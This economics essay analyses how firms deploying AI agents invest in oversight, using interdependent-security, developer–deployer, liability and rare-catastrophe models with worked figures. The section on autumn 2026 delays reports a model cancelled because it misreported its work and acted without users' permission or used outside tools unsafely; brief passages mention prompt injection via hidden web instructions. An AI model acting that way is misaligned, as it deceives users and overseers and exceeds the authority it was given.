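In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) studied this problem using the example of airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. An airline that screens every bag it checks in can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a transferred bag that had started in Malta.

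Agents that exchange data and instructions across firms create a similar risk. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent deals with a supplier's sales agent. Each firm can filter out malicious instructions that strangers send to its own agent, but neither checks messages from the other's agent, because it trusts its business partner. Four quantities describe the situation:

- p is the yearly chance that an unprotected firm suffers a failure that starts with its own agent.
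- q is the yearly chance that an unprotected firm passes a failure on to its partner.
- L is the loss to a firm that suffers a failure.
- c is the yearly cost of protection, which prevents failures that start at the firm but not those that arrive from its partner.

The firm should protect itself if c is below pL when its partner is protected, but only if c is below pL(1 − q) when its partner is not. The second limit is lower because, in the model, two failures do no more damage than one, so the firm's protection is wasted whenever the partner's failure would have done the damage anyway.

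Suppose p is 10%, q is 30%, L is $5 million and c is $400,000. The firm would pay up to $500,000 for protection if its partner is protected, but only $350,000 if it is not. Its expected yearly costs are:

| | Partner protected | Partner unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Firm protects itself | $400,000 | $1,900,000 |
| Firm does not | $500,000 | $1,850,000 |

This gives two stable outcomes, in which either both firms are protected or neither is. They are stable because a firm that changed its choice alone would lose money. Both firms are $1.45 million a year better off when both are protected, but a firm that protected itself first would lose $50,000 a year until its partner followed.

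If protection costs $400,000, each firm needs only to be confident that the other will protect itself. At $700,000, that confidence would not be enough, because each firm could save $200,000 by leaving protection to the other, even though both would be far better off if both paid for it than if neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the firms would need an enforceable agreement to escape it.

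The example assumes that a failure is three times as likely to hurt the partner as the firm where it starts. That could happen if a sales agent forwards a forged invoice that does no harm until the retailer's agent pays it. But in Kunreuther and Heal's version for computer networks, a virus has to infect one machine before it can spread to the next, so q cannot exceed p. If q were 10%, the firm would pay up to $450,000 for protection whatever its partner did, so both firms would buy it at $400,000.

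But a firm may have many partners, and small risks from each add up. With p still at 10% and each unprotected partner having a 5% chance of passing on a failure, the results are:

| Unprotected partners | Chance that at least one passes on a failure | Most the firm would pay for protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $500,000 |
| 1 | 5% | $475,000 |
| 5 | 23% | $386,900 |
| 20 | 64% | $179,200 |
| 50 | 92% | $38,500 |

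On a computer network, the limit falls towards zero because a virus can spread to every machine. It falls much less for airlines, because a bomb can explode only once and is less likely to reach any particular airline when there are more of them. Agents can do both kinds of harm, since an agent can copy a malicious instruction to every partner but can send a particular payment to only one.

The assumption that a second failure adds no damage fits the theft of a customer list or a loss that bankrupts the firm, but not a series of wrong payments. If losses add up, protection is worth pL to the firm regardless of what its partners do. The firm still ignores the harm it passes on to them, but their carelessness no longer gives it a reason to spend less on protection.

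A firm can also check what arrives from its partners, as El Al did with transferred bags when other airlines did not. If a filter on partners' messages cut q from 30% to 10%, it would save a protected firm with an unprotected partner $1 million a year. It would also make the firm's own protection worth buying at $400,000.

### Getting everyone to protect themselves

In the two-firm example, fining each unprotected firm slightly more than $50,000 a year would make protection the better choice for both, so neither would pay the fine. A subsidy of the same size to just one firm would also work, because the other would then protect itself without a subsidy. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen bags and let them refuse bags from airlines that do not. A large company could similarly refuse to connect its agents to those of unprotected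 suppliers.

With more firms, a larger group may have to protect themselves before the rest follow. In a later paper also titled *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther study the smallest group whose protection would lead everyone else to follow, and prove that it is also the cheapest such group. Suppose 21 firms all exchange data with one another, protection costs $400,000 and the other figures are as in the table. A firm will protect itself once no more than four of its partners are unprotected, so 16 firms would have to commit before the last five followed. The number would be smaller if a few central firms, such as the operator of a marketplace where agents trade, accounted for most of the risk.

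### When attackers move to weaker firms

One firm's protection can also make other firms less safe, just as a visible burglar alarm may send the burglar to the house next door. Firms that count diverting an attack as a gain can spend too much on protection.

Suppose ten firms use similar agents, and each year an attacker picks one unprotected firm at random and does $5 million of damage. Each firm's expected loss is $500,000 a year, so none will pay $700,000 a year for protection. If three firms buy it anyway, perhaps because their insurers insist, the other seven each face a one-in-seven chance of attack. Their expected loss rises to $714,000, so they buy protection too. The ten firms now spend $7 million a year to prevent $5 million of damage, and no firm can safely stop, because it would become the attacker's only target.

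This depends on attackers being able to see which firms are protected. Kunreuther and Heal describe research by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt on LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars have it, so it discourages car theft in general. In high-crime areas, an additional LoJack benefited society by as much as 15 times its cost, but owners received less than a tenth of that benefit. A firm that advertises its agent's defences may therefore push attackers towards other firms, while a hidden monitor may protect firms that did not pay for it.

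In a related theory from *Interdependent Risk and Cyber Security* (Shim, 2010), firms overinvest in protection against targeted attacks, such as hacking into a particular company, and underinvest against untargeted ones, such as viruses. Agents face both kinds, since a forged message to a bank's payment agent has a particular victim, while an instruction hidden on a public web page may affect any agent that reads it.

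Shim also used Korean business surveys from 2007 and 2008 and found that firms hit by targeted attacks invested less in security than those hit by untargeted ones. This does not show whether either group invested too much, because the surveys do not measure how much each firm should have invested. Attackers could also have targeted some firms because those firms had already invested little.

### How developers and deployers divide the work

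A deployer's supplier can also reduce the amount of oversight it needs. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that sells access to a language model to several competing deployers. The example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The companies act in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to pay for.
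2. Each deployer negotiates a fee with the developer.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add.
4. The deployers compete by choosing how much to sell.

Accidents cost the deployers money through penalties and lost reputation, but in the main version of the model they cost the developer nothing directly. The developer still has a reason to invest, because deployers will pay more for a safer model. Its training benefits every deployer, while a deployer's own training benefits only that deployer. For each unit sold, the cost of accidents that more training could prevent is

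b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the deployer's safety training and n is the developer's, both measured by amount of training data. The constant ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's training carries over to the deployer's work. The size of the preventable cost is b, and β determines how quickly that cost falls. The formula has the same shape as Gordon and Loeb's power family. Tsoy also assumes that the deployers are alike and that AI lowers their costs without driving any of them out of business.

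Each deployer has a target for total safety and adds whatever the developer has not supplied. If the target is 100 units and the developer's training supplies 60, the deployer adds 40. If the developer raises its contribution to 80, the deployer cuts its own to 20 and the product is no safer. The developer makes the product safer only if it contributes more than 100 units.

Competition raises the deployers' target above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, but the rivals' losses cancel out part of that gain for the industry. With five deployers and β = 1, Tsoy's formulas give these safety levels, where 100 is the level that maximises industry profit:

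| Similarity of the deployers' products (0 to 1) | Level deployers choose | Best level for profits and consumers' gains combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 120 | 138 |
| 0.5 | 153 | 158 |
| 0.8 | 191 | 176 |

The last column counts what consumers gain from the product but not the harm that accidents do to them. On that measure, the deployers seem to invest too much when their products are very similar. If the harm to consumers is as large as the deployers' own accident costs and safety training could prevent all of it, the best level in the bottom row rises to 239, and the deployers fall 20% short of it. Tsoy notes that counting harm to consumers does not always favour more investment. Safety training lowers costs and so increases sales, and each sale may bring some harm that training cannot prevent.

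The developer may invest too little in training because it must share the gain with deployers. Suppose it charges a flat fee, negotiation gives it half of each deployer's gain, and ρ is 0.5. As long as deployers still add their own training, the developer does only a quarter of the training that would maximise industry profit. The products are no less safe, because the deployers make up the difference, but each pays separately for work the developer could have done once for all of them. The deployers would gain by jointly paying the developer to do more, but each negotiates alone.

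If the developer does enough that deployers add nothing, any shortfall in its investment makes the products less safe. But the developer will not necessarily underinvest. Deployers in a very competitive market will pay a lot for an advantage over their rivals, and the higher fees can lead the developer to invest more than would maximise industry profit.

### Making the developer liable

In Tsoy's model, moving part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer raises the developer's fee but doesn't change safety investment or anyone's profits. The developer charges more to cover its new costs, and the deployers can afford the increase because they pay less for accidents.

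That result depends on both companies being able to pay for the harm. If the deployers cannot pay but the developer can, moving liability to the developer could increase safety investment.

New liability makes each accident more expensive, which encourages safety training, but it also reduces sales and profits, which leaves less to gain from that training. Suppose β is 1. If the new liability doubles the cost of preventable accidents and there are no unpreventable accidents to pay for, total safety training rises by about 41%. But if the cost of preventable accidents rises by only 10%, and payments for unpreventable accidents use up a fifth of the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the cost of supply, total safety training falls by about 6%.

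### Whether weak rules can backfire

In Tsoy's model, which assumes perfect enforcement, rules that set a minimum level of safety never reduce total safety investment. A minimum forces deployers to do more only if it is above their target. A minimum for the developer may only shift work from the deployers to the developer, although that can still save money. Very strict rules can lead deployers to stop using AI or the developer to leave the market.

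In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari find instead that weak rules can reduce safety in a model with one developer and one deployer. Tsoy attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of safety costs and their lack of a detailed model of competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, a weak rule cannot lower total safety because the deployer restores it to its own target whenever the developer does less. But a rule that made the developer cut back could do harm if deployers lacked the skill or access to make up the difference. Both results are theoretical, so a regulator would have to find out how deployers actually respond.

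Tsoy's model covers relatively small and frequent errors, such as bad advice or offensive replies, whose rate falls predictably with more training data. It excludes catastrophic risks, so it gives no reason to expect that competition will make firms guard against disasters.

Tsoy also argues that competition between developers would lower fees without changing safety investment. But no developer in the model has to choose between testing for longer and launching first.

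### When oversight means launching later

Testing takes time as well as money, and competition can make the delay cost more than the testing itself. Suppose the firm in the worked example, whose agent has a 12% chance of a $5 million failure, tests the agent before launch. Each halving of the risk costs $100,000 and takes one week.

| Profit lost per week of delay | Best testing time | Testing budget | Chance of failure |
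|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 14 days | $205,600 | 2.9% |
| $100,000 | 7 days | $105,600 | 5.8% |
| $300,000 | Less than half a day | $5,600 | 11.5% |
| More than $315,900 | None | $0 | 12% |

When a firm waits, a rival earns part of the profit it loses, so that part is not a loss to society. If $80,000 of a $100,000 weekly loss went to an equally safe rival, the delay would cost the two firms together only $20,000 a week. The best testing budget for the two firms combined would then be about $179,300, and the chance of failure would fall to 3.5%. The firm on its own would budget only $105,600, because it counts the profit that goes to its rival as a cost.

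Rivals may therefore all want more time and still not take it. Suppose two developers could each avoid $200 million of expected losses by testing for another month. Waiting costs a developer $50 million if its rival also waits and $300 million if its rival launches. Each is $150 million better off if both wait than if both launch. But if more than $150 million of the extra $250 million lost by waiting alone goes to the rival, each developer does better by launching, whatever the other does. If many customers would rather postpone their purchase than switch, the rival gains less, and both developers could wait without a binding agreement.

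Trout calls the race for market share among leading AI developers existential and argues that it unbalances their research spending.

### Two delays in autumn 2026

OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help but less honest about what it had done. It also sometimes went ahead without the user's permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zeff described the cancellation as a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed the decision.

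Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend), and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

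Caution appears to have cost both companies money. OpenAI had already built its model and gave up the income from selling it. Anthropic may have more to lose from a delay because it is growing fast. Fortune put its revenue growth at about 47% in the third quarter. If the delay pushed all of that growth back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower. On the third quarter's revenue of $17 billion, that would be $2.8 billion. The actual cost is probably much smaller, because Anthropic is still selling its existing models and continuing smaller-scale research.

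A sceptic could reply that the delays were short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited only about a month longer than planned for a new version. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. But that estimate does not measure the main benefit Anthropic hopes for, a safer model, which depends on what its staff achieve in the six weeks.

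A company that cared only about profit might also have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other models the week before the cancellation (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so it already had new products to sell. Customers would be among the first to suffer from an agent that misreported its work or exceeded its instructions. OpenAI was also under investigation over the Hugging Face break-in, and another incident could have worsened its legal position.

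Neither case supports the extreme view that no developer will wait while its rivals keep going. The cases are only weak evidence against the more moderate view that developers wait for less time than would be best for everyone, because nobody outside the companies knows how much risk a longer delay would have removed. Both companies' leaders seem to think the pace is too fast. *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined other industry leaders in September in calling for slower development. One would expect such a call if each company would prefer that they all slow down.

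A delay that mainly protects outsiders is better evidence of caution, because customer dissatisfaction cannot explain it. According to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 when they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The safeguards were costly, but the developers did not hold the models back until they could rule out the danger. Anthropic's pause on releases goes further, since misuse mostly harms people who are not its customers. The pause has no fixed end date, and its cost will depend on how long the filters take to improve and what rivals release in the meantime.

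## Whether firms neglect rare, very large losses

A company that delays a product or adds a safeguard to prevent a disaster pays the cost immediately, while the disaster may never happen. Firms may therefore spend too little on preventing catastrophic losses. These are so rare that a firm may never have seen one, and large enough to threaten its survival or harm many people. An agent could cause such a loss by emptying clients' accounts or shutting down a hospital's computers. Low spending alone does not prove neglect, because a firm can have rational reasons for it.

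### Why a firm might decline good protection

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $200 million loss. For $10 million, the firm could redesign its systems and train its staff so that the loss could not happen for the next 20 years. Ignoring interest, this would save an average of $2 million a year, or $40 million in all. The firm might still decline for any of these reasons:

- **Misjudged odds.** If its managers think the yearly chance is 0.1%, the protection seems to save only $4 million.
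- **Short tenure.** A manager who expects to leave in four years may count only $8 million of the savings.
- **Limited losses.** If the firm is worth $40 million, it cannot lose more than that, so the protection saves its owners only $8 million.

In each case the firm spends nothing, so its budget cannot reveal the reason. Its response to a change in circumstances is more informative.

| Reason for low spending | What should raise spending | What should have little effect |
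|---|---|---|
| Misjudged odds | Better evidence about the risk, or a vivid disaster nearby | Higher damages, if managers treat the chance as zero |
| Short tenure | Pay that depends on what happens after the manager leaves | Better evidence about the risk |
| Limited losses | More assets at stake, or insurance priced according to care | Better evidence about the risk |

Pollution fell after Texas required oil companies to hold bonds. The rule mainly changed what small companies had to pay, so the fall fits the explanation that firms neglect very large losses because they would bear only part of them. Another possible explanation is that firms misjudge the odds of such losses. This is easiest to study in a laboratory, where researchers can set the true probability.

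### Experiments on small chances of loss

In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, with the chance of loss ranging from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of four cents. The same split appeared with a $40 loss, and it lasted through 50 rounds.

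If firms split in the same way, an industry's average spending could look right while hardly any firm spent the right amount. In the worked example from the Gordon–Loeb model, the best oversight budget is $205,600, which gives the lowest total cost, $349,900 a year. If half the firms spent nothing and the other half spent twice the best budget, average spending would be right, but the average total cost would be about $523,000. This is because the extra spending by cautious firms prevents much less harm than the missing spending by careless firms would have.

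*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment with large sums and very small probabilities in which many people also offered nothing, while many others offered surprisingly large amounts. These zero bids are harder to dismiss than zero bids over four cents, where people may simply not bother to work out a price. Fewer people in the experiment offered nothing when the probability was ambiguous, but making an ambiguous probability a thousand times larger barely changed what people would pay.

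Declining insurance can also be sensible. Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019), in *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, paid 1,730 people $5 for a typing task and then exposed them to a possible loss of $3. When the chance of loss was 5%, people bought no cover in 36.8% of choices and full cover in 18.6%. But those policies cost either 1.5 or 2.5 times the expected loss, so anyone who cared only about the average outcome, including a risk-neutral firm, would have refused them all. More tellingly, people generally insured a larger share of the loss when it was more likely, even at the same mark-up. All the standard theories the researchers tested predict either no difference or the opposite.

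An earlier set of laboratory studies, *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), also found that people preferred insuring against likely small losses to insuring against unlikely large ones. It suggested that people may not protect themselves when the probability of a loss is below some threshold. *Black Swan Protection* (Ozdemir and Morone, 2012) found no particular threshold in its experiment. The probability of a loss affected whether people bought insurance, and the size of the loss affected how much they paid.

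Later research questions whether people neglect rare losses when they know the odds. Jaspersen, Peter and Ragin (2022), in *Probability weighting and insurance demand in a unified framework*, cite experiments in which people who were told the true probabilities did not underinsure against rare, large losses. In one of these experiments, nearly all participants first earned $60 in a quiz and could then lose that money. Each made 18 insurance choices, one of which determined what they were paid. The expected loss and the insurer's mark-up stayed constant, so rarer losses were also larger. People bought more insurance against the rarer losses. *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events* likewise found that 63% of participants in a simulated hurricane market behaved consistently with standard economic theory when they knew the odds.

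The difference may lie in how people learn about a risk. Jaspersen and colleagues point to evidence that people often give rare events too much weight when they read the odds, but underestimate or ignore them when they learn from experience. Even people who correctly estimate the chance from their own past will often get zero. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, 82% of managers with 20 years' experience will never have seen one. Firms rarely know the true odds of an agent causing a disaster, so they are closer to people learning from experience than to people reading the odds.

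Stating a risk over a longer period may make firms less likely to neglect it. A 1% yearly chance of a loss, for example, becomes a 26% chance over 30 years. In six high-stakes experiments, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, 2020) found that this framing encouraged people to protect themselves, and that the effect lasted when they made repeated choices and saw the results. A firm could report an agent's risk to its board in the same way, but it would first need to estimate the yearly chance.

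### When finding out costs too much

Getting that estimate takes time and money. *Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) argues that this can lead even rational people to ignore a rare loss. An earlier draft, *Ignoring Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2001), describes three options: ignore insurance, buy it without investigating, or first pay a search cost to learn the probability of a loss and the price of insurance. Searching is worthwhile only if its expected result, after subtracting the search cost, is better than that of both alternatives.

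Suppose a firm's agent could cause a $50 million loss. The yearly chance is either 1% or 0.01%, and the firm does not know which. Protection that would prevent the loss costs $100,000 a year, so it is worth buying only if the chance is 1%. A $20,000 study would show which chance is correct.

| Manager's confidence that the chance is 1% | Expected loss without a study | Value of a study | Best choice |
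|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $14,900 | $8,000 | Ignore the risk |
| 5% | $29,750 | $20,000 | Either |
| 10% | $54,500 | $40,000 | Pay for the study |

The study is valuable because it could show that the chance is 1%, in which case the firm can spend $100,000 to avoid an expected loss of $500,000. A manager who is only 2% confident that the chance is 1% should not pay for the study. If the chance really is 1%, the firm will be badly underprotected, even though the manager decided correctly given the information available.

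Firms can avoid this problem by sharing the cost of a study. If 100 firms used the same agent and each thought there was a 2% chance that it was dangerous, the study would be worth $800,000 to them together, 40 times its price. A developer, an insurer or a regulator could pay for it and publish the result. Kunreuther and Pauly also expect that insurers and regulators can offset the cost of searching.

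A firm can get some of the same information cheaply from an insurance quote. If an insurer that has studied the risk offers $50 million of cover for $300,000 a year, it presumably thinks the yearly chance of a total loss is below 0.6%. In the 2001 draft, Kunreuther and Pauly also suggest combining several risks in one policy. Five separate 0.2% risks might each seem too small to consider, but together they amount to a 1% chance of loss, which may be enough to get a buyer's attention.

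Search costs do not fully explain why people neglect rare losses, because people often ignore probabilities even when they are given them. Kunreuther and Pauly describe a study of risky managerial decisions in which only 22% of participants asked for any information about probabilities. Researchers gave another group precise probabilities, and fewer than 20% mentioned them when explaining their thinking. In a further experiment, people judged an imaginary chemical plant about equally safe whether the chance of a deadly accident was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million.

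This last mistake is expensive with agents because they can repeat an action so many times. An agent that takes a million actions a year will fail ten times a year on average if its failure rate is one in 100,000, but only once every ten years if the rate is one in ten million. A manager who regards both failures as "very unlikely" could approve an agent that fails a hundred times as often as another.

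### How managers react to a disaster nearby

The experiments mostly tested individuals spending small sums, whereas firms have risk departments, advisers and more at stake. Trout reports that research on managers has found many of the same biases in firms, though firms in older industries that have already experienced catastrophes tend to manage them better.

Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, used hurricanes to test whether managers misjudge risk. After a hurricane, managers of firms near the disaster area began holding more cash and expressing more concern about hurricanes in their reports to investors, even though the firms' actual risk had not changed. Both reactions faded with time. Dessaint and Matray conclude that the gap between perceived and actual risk was large and that the extra cash was more than the firms needed.

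These managers overreacted to the risk rather than neglecting it. The study shows that managers' views of a risk can change when the risk itself has not, which is hard to explain by short tenure or limited losses. But it does not show that the firms held too little cash before the hurricane. If their usual level was right, their only mistake was the overreaction afterward.

Professional investors react similarly. *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?* (Fich and Xu, 2025) examined 357,649 votes on environmental proposals at US companies. Mutual funds based where a hurricane had just hit were more likely to support them, even at companies the hurricane had not affected. *Do Banks Overreact to Disaster Risk* (2026) cites other evidence that fund managers respond irrationally to climatic disasters in the short term.

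Reacting to an AI incident may be more reasonable, because firms know less about agents than about hurricanes and can learn from each failure. Suppose a manager thinks an agent's yearly chance of a serious failure is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, then hears that the same agent has failed at another firm. The 15% chance is now three times as likely as the 5% chance, so the manager's estimate should rise from 10% to 12.5%. With the failure function in the worked example, the firm should add about $32,000 a year to its oversight budget. Doubling the budget would be an overreaction, unless the incident revealed a kind of failure that the firm had not considered.

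Hurricanes can also lead firms to take more risk. Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa (2018) found that after a hurricane, moderately distressed firms closed some of their low-risk businesses, which left them more dependent on riskier ones. An unusually high share of these firms then failed. The most distressed firms did not do the same, apparently because their creditors stopped them. Aretz and colleagues interpret the pattern as risk-shifting, in which owners gain if a gamble succeeds and creditors bear much of the loss if it fails. The pattern is more consistent with owners taking risks because their own losses are limited than with owners misjudging the odds. A struggling firm might similarly give its AI agents more freedom after a bad year, although nobody has tested this.

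### Managers who leave before the loss

The manager who expects to stay for four years has a 96% chance of leaving before the $200 million loss happens, so declining the $10 million protection will almost certainly make their record look better. Trout quotes the sociologist John Downer's argument that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents, because management jobs last only a few years and company strategies have to satisfy investors every quarter.

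Short tenure matters most when a firm has to pay for protection long before it gets the benefit. If the firm could instead buy the same protection for $500,000 a year, even a manager who planned to leave in one year would compare that cost with a $2 million expected loss. Accounting rules reduce this problem for equipment, because companies spread its cost over its useful life. But companies generally have to deduct staff training costs from profit immediately, and training is an important part of agent oversight.

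Insurance can help by replacing a rare loss with a regular bill, as Trout points out. If a fair premium of $2 million a year would disappear once the firm installed the protection, a manager who stayed for six years would save $12 million in premiums, more than the protection cost. Without insurance, the same manager would have a 94% chance of seeing no financial benefit. The manager who stayed for only four years would still not be persuaded, because the savings would be $8 million, less than the protection cost.

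Much of the evidence that managers resist spending on safety comes from sociological studies of organisations and accidents. Trout notes that resistance does not prove a firm is spending too little, since some safety measures cost more than they are worth. Trout also cites two statistical studies. Nancy Rose's 1990 study of US airlines found that less profitable carriers, particularly small ones, had more accidents, and a 2003 study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe examined firms' finances and workplace safety. Trout summarises this research as showing that firms with low operating margins have less safe products or more workplace injuries.

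Airline crashes resemble catastrophic losses more than most workplace injuries do, because a typical airline goes years without a crash. But the link between low profits and crashes has several possible explanations. A manager trying to get through the year may put off maintenance, a firm near bankruptcy may have little left to lose, or a badly run airline may be both unprofitable and unsafe. To isolate the effect of expected tenure, researchers would have to compare managers about to leave with managers who face the same risk but expect to stay.

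### Protection that firms declined before a disaster

In the 1930s, US insurers began offering a policy that extended standard fire cover to other perils, such as tornadoes and explosions. Kunreuther and Pauly recount that few people bought it until 1938, when a hurricane struck New England for the first time in a century. Many property owners then wanted the policy, and many banks began to require it for a mortgage. The banks' requirement also applied to people who would otherwise have gone back to ignoring the risk.

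The owners of Texas power plants had more warning. In February 2011, freezing weather disabled or limited about 200 generating units and caused rolling blackouts for some three million customers. Federal investigators found that Texas regulators had recommended winter protection after a similar freeze in 1989, but that many owners had not maintained it. The investigators estimated that protecting an existing gas plant would cost between $50,000 and $500,000. Texas still left most of these measures voluntary.

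In February 2021, a long, severe freeze in Texas cut off power to more than 4.5 million people. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the economic losses at $80 billion to $130 billion. The bank estimated that protecting the state's 162 gas-fired plants against the cold would have cost no more than about $95 million. If that protection had prevented only $8 billion in losses, a tenth of the lower estimate, it would have been worth buying if the chance of such a freeze during the equipment's lifetime was above 1.2%. Texas had already had serious freezes in 1989 and 2011.

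Most of the damage fell on people other than the plants' owners, which explains part of the low spending. But the owners had a lot to gain from staying open. During the 2021 freeze, wholesale power sold for about $9,000 per megawatt-hour for several days. At that price, a 100-megawatt plant could earn $21.6 million a day before paying for fuel, which had also become very expensive. Even if fuel cost half of that, one extra day of operation every 20 years would have repaid a $500,000 investment. So some owners probably misjudged the odds or ignored benefits that would come too late for them.

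Some owners had reason to doubt that protecting their own plants would be enough. Frozen wells and pipelines cut the gas supply, so even a well-protected plant could have been left without fuel. The benefit of each owner's investment depended partly on what its suppliers did, as in Kunreuther and Heal's model of airline baggage. The case against individual owners is therefore weaker, and there is more reason for a rule covering the whole system.

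The lack of pandemic insurance before 2020 is weaker evidence of neglect. In 2018, the insurance broker Marsh, the reinsurer Munich Re and the data company Metabiota launched a policy covering businesses' lost income in an epidemic. Almost no businesses bought it before Covid-19, although the SARS outbreak of 2003 had already shown that a new virus could close businesses. The organisers of the Wimbledon tennis championships, however, reportedly paid about $2 million a year for pandemic cover from 2003 and recovered about $141 million after cancelling the 2020 tournament.

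Wimbledon's cover paid off, but at that price it was worth buying on average only if the yearly chance of a claim was above 1.4%, or about once in 70 years. A risk-neutral business that expected such a pandemic once a century would have been right to refuse it. Other businesses may have refused because they expected a government rescue, which many governments did provide, or because they doubted that an insurer would pay. Jaspersen and colleagues cite a survey in which people wanted a 20% discount to accept a 1% chance that their insurer would not pay a valid claim.

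Cases like these are also unrepresentative, because people investigate only the disasters that happened. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $200 million, and protection costs each firm $3 million a year. Each firm's expected loss is only $2 million a year, so every firm is right to decline the protection. About ten firms will still suffer the loss each year, and investigators will find that each had refused protection costing 1.5% of the damage. If all the firms had bought it, they would have spent $3 billion a year to prevent about $2 billion of losses.

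To show neglect, a researcher therefore has to compare the cost of protection with what people knew beforehand, and preferably include firms that declined protection and came to no harm. The Texas case partly meets this standard, because investigators had published a cost estimate ten years earlier and there had been two previous freezes. The pandemic case does not, because nobody knew the true odds and the price was not clearly a bargain.

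### Whether modest spending on cyber security is rational

In a 2016 study of more than 12,000 cyber incidents, Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation found that a typical incident cost the firm less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its yearly revenue. The firm spent about the same amount on computer security in a year. These figures suggest that many firms spend modestly on security because incidents usually cost them little.

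But a typical cost can be far below the average. In Romanosky's data, the median data breach cost $170,000, while the average was $5.9 million. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of a breach each year. If it assumes the median cost, its expected loss is $17,000, and under Gordon and Loeb's limit it should spend at most about $6,300. If it assumes the average cost, its expected loss is $590,000 and the limit is about $217,000.

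The very expensive breaches tend to involve large companies with millions of customer records, so a small firm that budgeted for the overall average would spend too much, and a large one that budgeted for the median would spend far too little. Romanosky's costs leave out customers' losses, so spending that is rational for the firm may still be too low for society as a whole.

In a survey published in 2018, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and others found that US companies tended to spend more on cyber security if they saw it as an important part of their internal controls over financial reporting. US law requires senior executives of public companies to vouch for those controls, so the result fits the idea that managers pay attention to risks they must personally answer for now. The survey does not show whether the firms that spent more were spending the right amount. Under such rules, managers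 might pay less attention to an agent that could do great damage without affecting the company's accounts.

### Why past losses are a poor guide

Very uneven losses make it hard for even a careful firm to set its budget from experience. Suppose an agent can fail in three ways:

| Failure | How often | Loss each time | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment | Ten times a year | $10,000 | $100,000 |
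| Leak of customer data | Once in 10 years | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Catastrophe | Once in 500 years | $500 million | $1 million |

The true expected loss is $1.2 million a year. But there is a 58% chance that the firm will see only wrong payments in its first five years, and its recorded losses will then average $100,000 a year, a twelfth of the true figure. Waiting longer helps little, because even after 50 years there is a 90% chance that the firm will never have had a catastrophe. If one happens in the first five years, the recorded average will exceed $100 million a year, more than 80 times the true figure.

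A firm worth only $20 million would expect the catastrophe to cost it $40,000 a year. It could ignore the catastrophe and still account for five-sixths of its expected loss. To an outsider, its budget would look the same as that of a large firm that had wrongly assumed a catastrophe could not happen.

Real losses come in many sizes, not just three. Some follow a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest loss and a measures how quickly larger losses become rarer. If m is $10,000 and a is 1.2, the average loss is $60,000, and the largest 1% of losses make up 46% of the total. A firm that has had 20 incidents has an 82% chance of never having had a loss in that largest 1%. If a is 1.1 instead, the average rises to $110,000, but 20 incidents are far too few to tell the two values apart. If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and the average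 of a firm's recorded losses never converges, however many it records. In practice, a firm's own losses cannot exceed its assets, so their average is finite.

Agents have an especially short record. If a firm has used one for two years without a catastrophe, the usual 95% upper limit on the yearly chance of a catastrophe is still 78%. Combining the records of 1,000 such firms would lower that limit to about 0.15%, but at that limit, a possible $500 million loss still means an expected loss of $750,000 a year for each firm. This assumes the firms' failures are independent. If they all use the same model, their combined record may be little more informative than one firm's two years, and it becomes less informative once the developer replaces the model.

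A firm can estimate how much damage its agent could do more easily than how likely that damage is, because the amount depends largely on which accounts and systems the agent can reach. Suppose an agent can make payments from accounts holding $40 million, and a payment cap that would prevent a total loss costs $20,000 a year in delays and extra approvals. The cap is worth buying if the yearly chance of that loss is above one in 2,000. The firm cannot work out the exact chance from its records, but its managers only have to judge whether it is above that figure. If they cannot rule that out, the cap is cheap protection, since they would have no chance to learn from such a loss.

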